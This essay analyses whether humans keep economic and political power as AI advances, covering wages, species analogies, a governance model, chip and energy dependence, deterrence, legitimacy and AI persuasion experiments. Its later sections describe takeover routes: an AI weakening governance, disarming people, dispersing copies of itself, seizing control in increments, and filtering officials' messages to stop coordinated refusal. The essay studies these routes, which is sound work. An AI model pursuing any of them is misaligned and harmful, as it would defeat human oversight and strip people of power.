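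Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies this to radiologists. Even if an AI system were better than a radiologist at judging an unusual case in context, the computing power for that case could diagnose thousands of routine scans instead. Leaving the unusual cases to the human may therefore be efficient. The gap in capability seems to create the human's niche here.

The argument depends on AI's time being scarce. If a hospital can cheaply run another copy of the AI, it doesn't have to choose between the unusual case and the routine scans. The radiologist can still find work, but only by charging no more than the extra copy costs.

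### Why the work may not pay enough to live on

The same limit applies to the person producing meals. She makes a fifth as many meals per hour as the AI, so nobody will pay her more than a fifth of the hourly cost of running it. If that cost falls from $50 to $1, the most she can earn falls from $10 an hour to 20 cents. Her comparative advantage is still in meals, since she could earn only 1 cent an hour by writing reports.

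Low wages would not matter if prices fell just as far. If meals required only labour, a day's wages would always buy the 16 meals she can produce in eight hours, however cheap AI became. But food also needs land and energy, and AI has other uses for both. In the table, the price of a meal is the cost of the AI labour that could make it plus the rent on the land.

| Cost of an AI hour | Land rent per meal | Price of a meal | Human wage per hour | Meals bought with a day's wages |
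|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.50 | $5.50 | $10.00 | 14.5 |
| $1 | $0.50 | $0.60 | $0.20 | 2.7 |
| $1 | $3.00 | $3.10 | $0.20 | 0.5 |

The rent rises in the last row because the owner of a solar farm would pay $3 for the land that produces one meal. The worker has a job and trades on the terms that comparative advantage predicts, but she can't afford to eat. She can't leave the economy and grow her own food either, because she would have to pay the same rent. For someone in her position, ownership rights would matter more than skills. If she owned enough land to grow three meals a day, she could rent it out for $9 and buy almost three meals without working.

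The gains from trade are measured against what each side could do without trading, and people without land or energy could do very little. In terms of Chesson's condition, trade gives people a separate activity, but to stay alive they still need resources that AI also uses.

In Restrepo's model, from a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. People would not necessarily become poor. If computing power stayed scarce and valuable, wages could be high even as a tiny share of a huge economy.

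Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is more pessimistic. In the short run, it may be much easier to make more AGIs than to build more factories and equipment, so humans and AGIs would compete for too few machines and wages would fall. New technology might make labour productive enough to offset this. But Epoch AI expects technological progress to slow eventually, leaving land and energy as the main constraints, and calls wages below subsistence "highly plausible" in the long run.

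*On Comparative Advantage and AGI* reaches a similar conclusion about what the theory guarantees. It compares people to horses, which are still kept for entertainment, but in much smaller numbers than before the car. It accepts that demand for human athletes, entertainers and companions may last, but argues that no economic law ensures enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one, or good pay for them.

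In the discussion of *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one hopeful reply is that people have always found profitable ways to work alongside automated production, and that they will own the wealth AI creates and spend it on human pursuits. One participant accepts that comparative advantage does not guarantee people enough to eat, but thinks the important question is what automation will plausibly do to wages, not what is mathematically possible. The effect on wages depends on how cheap AI systems become to run and how easily their owners can add more.

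This reply has some force while computing power is expensive and people still own nearly everything. Its claim that people will find new kinds of work is about wages. That claim is weaker if AI can be copied cheaply, because an AI that can do nearly all cognitive work could usually learn the new job too. Its claim that people will spend their wealth on one another is about ownership. Comedians and carers cannot support themselves by serving only one another, because none of them produces food. Some of them must own land and energy, or have something that the owners want.

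People could also protect their work by law. Hardin describes unions, minimum wages, cartels and laws against monopoly as ways to stop competition from reaching its natural end. He notes that an established monopoly gains power that helps it expand. A law that reserved certain jobs for humans would reduce the overlap between human and AI niches as long as humans could enforce it.

### The argument from other species

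A more optimistic argument starts from the claim that animals and people with conflicting aims usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference, and that one side rarely destroys or enslaves the other. In mutualism, each side provides something useful. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves hunt rodents close to their young, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. People could exterminate bees, but they need bees to pollinate crops.

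One side avoids another when it would lose more by fighting than by keeping away. Swimmers move away when they see jellyfish, and criminal gangs often divide up territory because a desperate enemy becomes more dangerous to fight as it nears defeat. Most relationships are indifferent, like the one between people and plankton.

Defenders of the argument also deny that AI's greater capability would change these proportions. An AI system that found it easier to kill people would also find it easier to avoid or cooperate with them. For example, people have never hired ants to inspect narrow pipes, partly because they can't communicate with ants, but AI could communicate with people. The defenders conclude that, without evidence that capability favours destruction over avoidance or cooperation, humans should expect the usual outcome.

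Extinctions give several reasons to doubt this. One is that a count of present relationships leaves out the species that people have already destroyed. New Zealand's moa, which were large flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of people's arrival. Europeans first described Steller's sea cow in 1741, and it was extinct by 1768.

The record also suggests that greater human capability can create new dangers for other species. Hunters with spears could not threaten blue whales, but crews with steamships and explosive harpoons killed nearly all of them in the twentieth century. Greater capability also helped to save the whales, since governments could monitor their numbers and agree to stop commercial hunting, but they needed that protection only because people had become able to exterminate them.

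Competition can remove a population without any hostility. Hardin quotes Charles Darwin's account of cattle in Yorkshire, where longhorns displaced the ancient black cattle and were then displaced by shorthorns. Farmers replaced each breed because the next one suited them better, as employers might replace workers with AI. Darwin also wrote that the imported hive bee was rapidly exterminating Australia's small stingless bee. Stingless bees still live there, so displacement can be slower or less complete than it looks at first.

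The examples fit Chesson's condition better than they fit a general tendency towards peace. Jellyfish and plankton survive alongside people largely because they need almost nothing that people want. Bees survive partly because they supply something that people would find hard to replace. Animals did badly mostly when people wanted to eat them or farm their land. Wild mammals now make up only a few per cent of the weight of all mammals on Earth, and people and their livestock make up nearly all the rest. AI that needed large areas of land and most of the available electricity would affect people more as farmers affect wild animals than as swimmers affect jellyfish.

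Survival is also a low standard. Defenders of the argument accept that mutualism with AI might resemble domestication, and point out that a pet cat may live better than a wild one. But chickens outnumber people about three to one and have no power. If an AI system kept people well fed because they were useful, they would be lucky in Barry's sense, but only until the system found a substitute that needed fewer resources.

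### A model of mutualism under governance

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) examines when mutualism between humans and AI would be stable. In its model, people need AI for memory, prediction and physical work, and AI needs people for data, energy, maintenance, legal permission and acceptance. The model describes every human and AI by physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and gives each AI a further variable for how far it has developed. Because the model has many dimensions, it is a useful test of whether having many dimensions creates stability.

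The central equation is easiest to follow for a single variable *x*:

d*x*/d*t* = *b* − *ax* − ν*x*³

Here *b* is outside support, and the last term stops *x* from growing without limit. The number *a* is the sum of three restraining forces (self-limitation, governance and conflict) minus the strength of mutualism. If *a* is positive, there is one equilibrium, and the system returns to it from any starting point. If *a* is negative and *b* is zero, the equilibrium at zero is unstable, so a small disturbance pushes *x* away from it, but the last term limits how far.

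The full model has a matrix in place of *a*, but the condition is much the same. Chakraborty proves that the equilibrium is unique and stable if the weakest combined restraint is greater than the strongest effect of mutualism. Adding variables does not help unless each of them has enough restraint. Mutualism makes the condition harder to meet, because two sides that help each other grow also amplify each other's disturbances. Conflict makes it easier to meet, because in the equation conflict pulls every variable back towards zero.

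The paper calls any balance point a "coexistence equilibrium", but the definition does not require humans to do well there. With strong restraints and no outside support, the only stable balance has every variable at zero. The proof therefore shows that the system settles down, but not that humans keep a share of anything.

Chakraborty simulates a simpler version with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. The baseline run, which has moderate governance, scores 0.991 on an index of coexistence and 0 on an index of AI domination. Without governance, coexistence falls to 0.320 and domination rises to 0.452. With too much governance, AI doesn't dominate, but coexistence is only 0.352 because the restrictions suppress AI's development and the benefits it could bring. Recovery from a shock to governance takes 85 units of time under these restrictions, compared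 with less than 8 in the baseline.

Even with governance, the outcome depends heavily on the starting point. Of 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and initial governance, 52.5 per cent end in coexistence, 40.5 per cent in AI domination, and 7 per cent in a poor arrangement that benefits neither side much. These are shares of an evenly spaced grid, not estimates of how likely each outcome is in reality. Low or moderate initial AI development mostly leads to coexistence, whatever the initial level of governance, and high initial development leads to domination. The simulations therefore have a tipping point, as the tipping argument predicts, and coexistence requires AI development to start below it.

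The model's measure of mutual benefit hides the most worrying case, in which AI does not need people. It scores each pair of human and AI by averaging how well the AI's supplies match the human's needs and how well the human's supplies match the AI's needs. If AI meets people's needs perfectly and needs nothing from them, the score is still one half, and the equations give both sides the same benefit. The score also compares only the proportions of what each side offers, so a person who could supply one watt of electricity would match an AI's needs as well as a power station would. A growing gap in capability therefore does not reduce people's usefulness in the model, although it is the main reason to expect that AI would stop needing them.

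The most important assumption in the stability proof is that governance is a fixed quantity, set from outside, which AI cannot weaken by becoming more powerful. Suppose that self-limitation is 0.4, governance is 1, conflict is 0 and mutualism is 1. Then *a* is 0.4, and the equilibrium is stable. If AI uses its growing influence to halve the strength of governance, *a* falls to −0.1 and the equilibrium becomes unstable, so a small disturbance can push the system away from it. Governance does vary in the simulations, but with a built-in tendency to recover. Chakraborty leaves the modelling of the governments, companies and citizens who would set the rules to future work, and acknowledges that the present version omits strategic behaviour, hidden information and deliberate deception.

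In EleutherAI's model, by contrast, monitoring weakens as uncooperative AI gains ground. Governance could protect a human niche, as a predator can protect a weaker species from a stronger one, but only if AI cannot weaken that governance.

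## Control of chips, energy and machines

People would also have some power over AI if it needed things that only they could supply. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gives the standard theory of this kind of power. One party depends on another to the extent that it wants something the other controls and cannot easily get it elsewhere. Emerson's central claim is that

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

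For example, a bank has a lot of power over a builder who badly needs a loan and has nowhere else to borrow. If a second bank opens in the town, the first loses much of that power, even though it is as rich as before.

On this theory, power is a property of a relationship, not of either party in it. Emerson thinks the idea of "generalized power", unconnected to any particular relationship, is probably meaningless if taken literally. He also observes that power relations often form a circle, as they did among Alder, Birch and Cedar.

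Each party in a relationship can depend on the other, so there are two amounts of power to measure. The difference between them shows who has the advantage. Their sum, which Gulati and Sytch (2007) call joint dependence in their work on relations between organisations, shows how much is at stake for the pair. Two casual friends and two inseparable ones may be equally balanced, but the inseparable friends have far more power over each other.

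Emerson expects unbalanced relationships to change, because the stronger party makes demands and the weaker one looks for ways to escape them. The weaker party can do this in four ways:

- want less of what the stronger party controls
- find another source of it
- give the stronger party something new to want, such as status
- cut off the stronger party's alternatives, usually by forming a coalition, as workers do in a union.

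This resembles the ratio model with *m* below 1, in which a side that falls behind tends to recover. But AI is currently the more dependent side, so the balancing would first reduce humans' power, as AI systems or the companies that run them looked for other sources of whatever people could withhold. If people later became the more dependent side, they would have the same reason to look for alternatives to AI, but they might be much worse at finding them. Emerson also describes weaker parties who change their values so that obeying is less painful, which leaves the imbalance unchanged.

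### What AI needs from people

AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and repairs. Chip production is the most concentrated part of this supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

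Many of these supplies are scarce. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article on the agency's findings, gives waiting times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. The IEA still expects data centres to nearly double their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours, which would be about 3 per cent of world demand.

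The largest data centres use a lot of power, but there are many others. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a New Carlisle site shared by Amazon and Anthropic first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. All the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, used an average of about 55,000 MW in 2025. Even at full load and with cooling included, the three largest sites would use only about 7 per cent of that. Closing a few sites would therefore disrupt AI much less than stopping chip production.

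So far, these shortages give some people power over others. A memory maker can charge a data-centre owner more, but neither is bargaining with an AI system. The supply chain would give humans power over AI only if the people who run it were willing to refuse sales to an AI system, or to a company acting on its advice, and could stop others from making those sales.

### Why hardware is easier to control than software

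Compute governance, the regulation of AI through the computing power it uses, relies on the physical differences between hardware and software. Anyone who obtains a copy of an AI model can make a thousand more at almost no cost, and the original owner may never know. A chip, by contrast, can be in only one place, and making another takes a factory that costs billions of dollars.

Aguirre would enforce his proposed caps on computing power partly through the hardware. Developers would have to report how much computing power they use, and chips could have built-in security features like those in modern phones. He thinks this is feasible because only a few companies make specialised AI hardware, so governments could monitor compliance and enforce the rules through them.

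Epoch AI's ranking is good evidence that outsiders can count hardware. Epoch finds data centres through company announcements and news reports, then studies satellite images and building permits. When it doesn't know which chips a site has, it can estimate the site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. It reports that about 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But small sites, especially those below 100 MW, are harder to find, and 25 sites of 40 MW would together have about as much power as New Carlisle.

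The number of chips is also an unreliable measure of what AI can do. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If that continued, AI could lose 90 per cent of its electricity and, a year later, do as many of today's tasks as before. It would still lose the more demanding work, since generating video or carrying out a long series of actions can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

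Withholding electricity would also work faster than withholding chips. If every chip lasts five years and the number in use doubles every year, about half the chips are less than a year old. If sales then stopped, it would take about four years for half of all the chips to wear out. A power cut works at once, unless the site has its own supply. Some data-centre developers in the United States are building gas-fired generators on site because connecting to the grid takes too long. The IEA expects such generators to supply 15,000 to 27,000 MW by 2030. A site with its own generators would be harder to switch off from outside, but it would still need gas, which now arrives through pipelines that people operate.

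The closest thing to a real test of withholding chips is the United States' restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which have varied in degree since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. This compares only two sites, and the restrictions may not explain the whole gap, but it suggests that chips are hard to replace for several years, even for a rich country that is trying. Huawei's use of its own chips also fits Emerson's prediction that the dependent side will look for another source. If people often threatened to withhold chips, AI systems and their owners would have more reason to look for other sources too.

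### How long AI would need human workers

AI would need people much less if robots could build and repair its hardware. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy without human workers could grow. It uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and figures for the buildings and equipment each industry holds. It adds the cost of robots and computer chips in place of workers.

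The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the maximum growth rate of such an economy. If its factories, mines and power stations can replace whatever wears out and also build a complete second set in a year, the economy can double every year. Growth is limited today because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and extra factories need workers. Robots would remove the need for workers. Binder finds that the economy could double about once a year if it reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a more technical version of the argument, notes that other estimates assuming full automation are similar, including one by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote *The Industrial Explosion* for the research group Forethought.

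That rate applies only once the automated economy exists. Binder thinks total production would take several years to double if AGI arrived today, because there are few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. So even on an estimate that favours rapid automation, AI would depend on human workers for some years after it could match them at cognitive work.

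Binder argues that robots would be cheap and that their hardware is already good enough. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would cover its cost in six weeks. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. Robots have lacked a competent controller, and Binder thinks an AI that could do every remote job would be one, because some of those jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control.

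The remote-control examples show that the hardware is adequate for tasks people have chosen to do at a distance, but not that it is adequate for every repair in a chip factory. As examples of what AI-controlled robots can do now, Binder gives folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, and he says that current AI systems are not close to AGI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 indicators of an economic transformation, and as of July it reported no decisive evidence of one. One of its measures is the share of a product's price that goes to machines and other capital, rather than to workers, along the whole supply chain. In an industry that could reproduce itself without people, workers' share would be close to zero.

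Some commenters on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* thought that advanced chips would slow growth more than the calculation suggests, because ASML's most advanced machines are very hard to make in large numbers. The author replied that chip production is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could be expanded even at great expense, but conceded that the calculation's tables might obscure such a bottleneck within a larger industry.

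A task that people still have to do matters more for power than for growth. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 could all do the last one. That is a good reason to expect growth to continue. But if nothing works until that task is done, the people who do it could stop everything by refusing. In Emerson's terms, their power depends on how hard they are to replace, and doing only a twentieth of the work does not make them easier to replace. ASML has power over chipmakers because it, too, is hard to replace.

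Technicians would have to refuse together, though, because an AI system with money could hire whichever ones were willing, and each would know that someone else might take the job. Binder makes a similar point about laws against automation. If one American state banned robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state, and if every country but one banned them, the one that allowed them would become vastly richer. He concludes that "someone would say yes". A coalition has a better chance where there are few suppliers, so a refusal by TSMC or ASML would be much harder to get around than a refusal by electricians. But it would work only until AI or its owners could make the chips themselves.

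If people lose this hold over AI, most of them could also lose power over other people. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes and fight wars, and Binder thinks this need has helped make governments accountable to them. He argues that rulers who live off oil revenue can ignore their people, and that full automation could put every government in that position.

### What withholding would cost people

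Even if AI never found a substitute for what humans supply, people might become unable to endure the losses from withholding it. The table gives illustrative losses, out of 100, if humans and AI stopped dealing with each other.

| Situation | Loss to AI | Loss to humans |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs people, who can manage without it | 90 | 10 |
| AI finds substitutes | 10 | 10 |
| People come to rely on AI | 90 | 90 |
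| Both | 10 | 90 |

Suppose an AI system is about to take something worth 30 to each side. In the first row, people can credibly threaten to cut it off, because they would lose 10 to protect 30, and the AI would lose 90 to gain 30. In the second row, carrying out the threat would be worthwhile for people, but the AI could ignore it. In the third row, a cut-off would badly harm the AI, but it might doubt that people would accept a loss of 90 to protect 30.

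Neither side has an advantage in the second and third rows, so a score based on the difference between the sides would be the same for both, even though the two situations call for different remedies. Slowing the automation of chip factories would help keep AI dependent on people, but it would not help a hospital that could no longer treat patients without AI. The hospital would need trained staff, and equipment that works without AI.

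The IEA notes that the main AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. These figures measure use rather than dependence, since a person who uses AI every day may still be able to do the work without it. A customer who can choose among several AI services also depends less on any one of them. If one system became dangerous, people could cut it off and switch to a rival, which would be much less disruptive than giving up AI altogether. This would not help if the rivals ran on the same underlying model or had the same reason to resist.

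The people who could most easily cut off the supply would often lose the most by doing so. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres, and the IEA expects the figure to rise by 75 per cent in 2026. The companies can no longer pay for all this spending themselves, so lenders and investors would share the loss. A government with the legal right to order a shutdown might still hesitate, because its tax revenue and public services would suffer too.

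### Deterrence by the weaker side

People could also threaten to destroy things that AI values. Bales suggests that this could be why humans kept Earth in his example of a galaxy run by AI. If humans had very destructive weapons that they could still use after a surprise attack (a second-strike capability), even purely selfish AI systems might decide that Earth's resources were not worth the risk of retaliation.

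A simple calculation shows what this requires. Let *V* be the value to AI of the resources it could take, *L* the loss it would suffer from successful retaliation, and *q* the chance that retaliation succeeds. If AI gets nothing when retaliation succeeds, attacking has a negative expected value when

*q* > *V* / (*V* + *L*)

Suppose the resources are worth 1 unit to AI. If humans could destroy 99 units of what it already has, a chance of retaliation above 1 per cent would be enough to deter it. If they could destroy only 1 unit, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. If AI had moved nearly everything out of range, so that humans could destroy only 0.1 units, the chance would have to be above 91 per cent.

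Humans could deter an AI without being able to win a war against it or holding any particular share of total power. France built its nuclear force during the Cold War on this reasoning. It could not have defeated the Soviet Union, but it could have destroyed enough Soviet cities that conquering France would not have been worth the losses. A partial arrangement could therefore survive a very large gap in overall strength, as long as the weaker side's weapons still worked.

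Greater capability would probably help AI weaken the deterrent. An AI could look for ways to track missile submarines or disrupt the orders to fire, which would reduce *q*. It could also spread its hardware and copies of itself across many places, which would reduce *L*. The largest data centres are easy targets, and the IEA reports that attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones, but destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the AI elsewhere.

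The weapons would also make people a threat to AI, which is one of Bales's reasons for AI to seek control over them. An AI system might try to disarm people early, while it still had little that they could destroy. It might leave them alone if it thought an attack would probably fail, or if it trusted them to use the weapons only in defence.

Retaliation would be terrible for people too, especially if it meant using nuclear weapons or destroying power grids that kept them alive. They might threaten it to prevent their own extermination, but an AI system would have little reason to believe they would retaliate over one power station or one seat on a company's board. It could then take control in steps each too small to provoke retaliation. If companies replaced their workers with robots because the robots were cheaper, nobody would have attacked anyone, and people might never think retaliation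 was justified.

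## Legitimacy and willing obedience

People who cannot retaliate can still refuse to cooperate. Strikes and mutinies have brought down governments that controlled nearly all the weapons, usually after many people had stopped believing that the government had a right to rule. An agent has legitimacy when others accept its right to decide, and this acceptance brings compliance without force. If humans could keep legitimacy and AI could not obtain it, humans would have a form of power that did not depend on weapons, land or chips.

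### Why the many obey the few

Rulers are physically much weaker than the people they rule. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, concluded that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. He thought this true even of despots. The sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead the soldiers who did the driving "like men, by their opinion".

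Hume used "opinion" to mean three beliefs: that the government benefits people generally, that the rulers have a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property. He considered fear secondary. A tyrant can physically overpower only a few people by himself, so others fear him only because they expect someone to carry out his orders. A ruler can therefore stay in power even if hardly anyone respects him, as long as each person thinks everyone else will obey.

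In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority. Traditional authority, such as a hereditary prince's, rests on long custom. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to a particular person, such as a prophet or a war leader. Legal authority rests on rules, so people obey whoever holds the office of tax inspector.

Weber added that rulers need a staff, and that pay and honour help keep it loyal. A medieval vassal paid for his own soldiers and courts, so his lord had to share power with him. Modern states ended this arrangement. Their officials do not own the money they pay out or the weapons they control, and if they disagree with an order, they can withhold little but their own work.

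### Why resistance needs coordination

An official who refuses an order alone usually just loses his job. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem, in which people can stop a ruler from abusing his power only if enough of them resist together.

Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler faces two groups, farmers and merchants, with 8 units of wealth each. He takes 6 from the merchants. Challenging him costs each group 1 unit and succeeds only if both groups join in. If they do, the merchants end up with 7 units instead of 2, but the farmers end up with 7 instead of 8, so the farmers have no immediate reason to help. The ruler can exploit this by robbing one group and leaving the other alone.

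The farmers may still benefit if helping now convinces future rulers that the two groups will always defend each other. Helping means losing 1 unit to prevent a possible loss of 6, so it is worthwhile if they would otherwise have more than a 1 in 6 chance of being the next victims. The groups also have to agree on what counts as an abuse. A written constitution can help by letting everyone know in advance which acts they should resist together.

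Weingast calls limits on rulers self-enforcing when it is in the rulers' own interest to respect them. The equilibrium is stable because a ruler who oversteps meets resistance that pushes him back, but it depends on what the groups involved expect of each other, which can change. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, report that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had an estimated half-life of 16 years. If the rate of failure were constant, one in eight would last 48 years. This is a poor record for an arrangement that is supposed to maintain itself, although citizens do not necessarily lose all their power when a constitution fails, since they may soon get another one.

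### When machines hold the posts

Hume and Weingast both assume that rulers need people to carry out their orders. Suppose a government has 100 officials and an order takes effect only if at least 60 of them carry it out. Any 41 officials can block it by refusing. If machines that always comply take over some of the posts, blocking the order still takes 41 refusals, but fewer people are left who could refuse.

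| Posts held by machines | Posts held by humans | Share of humans who must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 41% |
| 20 | 80 | 51% |
| 40 | 60 | 68% |
| 50 | 50 | 82% |
| 59 | 41 | 100% |
| 60 | 40 | Blocking is impossible |

Humans lose most of their ability to block orders well before machines hold 60 posts. If each human official independently has a 60 per cent chance of refusing, an order is almost certain to fail when there are no machines. The chance of blocking it falls to about 12 per cent with 40 machines and less than 1 in 1,000 with 50, even though most of the human officials would still refuse.

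In reality, officials watch each other. Someone who sees 30 colleagues refuse is less afraid to be the thirty-first, so refusals tend either to spread or to die out. Machines that always comply would make refusals more likely to die out, because each official would know that the machines holding half the posts would never join in.

Citizens outside the government would lose influence too. In Desierto and Koyama's model in *The political power of civil society*, people who hold political positions weaken a ruler directly when they defect to the opposition. Ordinary citizens can do so only indirectly, by causing enough discontent to make governing harder, which may lead the people in political positions to defect. If machines held those positions and never defected, even large protests could not weaken the ruler in this way.

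The example depends on machines that always comply. Developers could build systems that refuse unlawful orders, and a government with 50 such machines might be harder to misuse than one with 100 frightened officials. But anyone able to retrain the machines could remove the refusals all at once, whereas a ruler who wants to change the minds of 50 people has to deal with each of them.

Legitimacy constrains human dictators and AI systems only if they depend on people's cooperation. A ruler who needs supporters has good reason to accept limits on his power, such as letting a council judge how he treats them, because people hesitate to back someone who could discard them after winning. An AI system that still needed human officials would have the same reason to accept limits, but only until it could replace them.

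### AI's own claim to legitimacy

AI might also gain legitimacy of its own, and people would then not want to resist it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that this has already begun. When a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan, or a hospital uses one to decide who gets extra care, people come to accept the program's decisions as objective and efficient. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe this as an extension of Weber's legal authority, but without the accountability that normally comes with an office.

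They think this kind of legitimacy is easily lost because it comes entirely from the people and institutions that rely on the system. A government that makes a serious mistake can hold hearings, apologise and change its leaders. They think an AI system can do none of these things, so one well-publicised failure can destroy people's trust in it.

Their best example is the algorithm the British government used to assign school-leavers' grades in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and the government dropped it after a public outcry and used teachers' assessments instead. Amazon similarly abandoned a recruitment program that learned to downgrade CVs containing the word "women's".

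But in another of their cases, Britain's welfare department used an automated system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. The department paused parts of the system after public criticism, but according to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues the underlying logic remains in use. The pupils had a ready alternative in their teachers' assessments, and many of their parents were voters whom ministers did not want to anger. Benefit claimants had less influence, and the staff who might have helped them relied on the same system. So a loss of trust does not remove an AI system unless someone has both the power and a practical way to replace it.

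These cases all involved programs that produced scores or classifications, and the claim that AI cannot explain itself also fits them better than it fits newer systems. A chatbot can give reasons, apologise and promise to do better, and many people may find it more convincing than a government spokesman. They may accept its apology even though nothing guarantees that its behaviour will change, as people have often accepted empty apologies from politicians.

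People can trust an AI system's answers without accepting its right to decide. A driver may trust a navigation app more than the transport minister without thinking that the app should set fuel taxes. A survey in which people said they trusted AI more than officials would therefore be weak evidence that they would accept AI rule, unless it also asked who should have the final say. But trust can lead to acceptance. If a minister regularly overrules an AI adviser and is regularly wrong, voters may start asking why the minister has the final say.

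### Experiments on AI persuasion

AI could gain acceptance faster if it were unusually good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI's persuasiveness, run between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation in which either an AI system or a human tried to persuade them. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with the control group.

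| Persuader | Preparation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
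| AI systems | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, had strong reasons to try hard because they voted on which topics to use and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. It narrowed their gap with the AI, but by an amount small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI systems' average.

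AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Groups that made more claims, whether human or AI, were more persuasive. Participants could hardly tell when they were being misled, since the share of their partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the partner had lied.

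This suggests that some human institutions would remove much of AI's advantage. An AI could not overwhelm its opponent with facts in a court or parliament that gave each side the same few minutes to speak. Rules like these would help only where people could enforce them, and most political discussion has no such limits.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity.

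Most of these effects faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### From persuasion to consent

The experiments show that people cannot expect to protect their influence by arguing better than AI, at least in text. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI could win consent to rule. Participants changed their views on one policy at a time, and lost nothing by doing so, while talking to a stranger who might have been human. Nobody asked them to give up the right to decide anything. People might resist an AI that openly asked for power more than one that argued about housing policy, although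 Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

But an AI system might not need to win general consent. Suppose all 100 officials are human again and 60 intend to refuse an order. The AI would need to change the minds of 20 of them, or one in three, for the order to go through. In the experiments, 48 per cent of participants who began by opposing a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. At those rates an AI would easily persuade enough officials, while the best human persuaders would barely manage it. Real officials would probably be harder to persuade than paid volunteers, because they might face prosecution and could discuss the order with trusted colleagues.

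An AI could also weaken resistance without persuading anyone that the order was right. Officials who wanted to refuse would have to believe that enough others would join them. A system that handled the government's messages could delay or filter them, or mislead each official about what the others were planning. On Hume's account of fear, this kind of mistaken belief can be enough to keep a ruler in power.

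One view is that legitimacy is an independent human asset. An army can seize a power station without making anyone believe it has a right to it. People can also withdraw the authority they delegate to AI, as they did with the exam algorithm. The fading effects in the persuasion experiments support this view, since an AI would have to keep earning consent for it to last.

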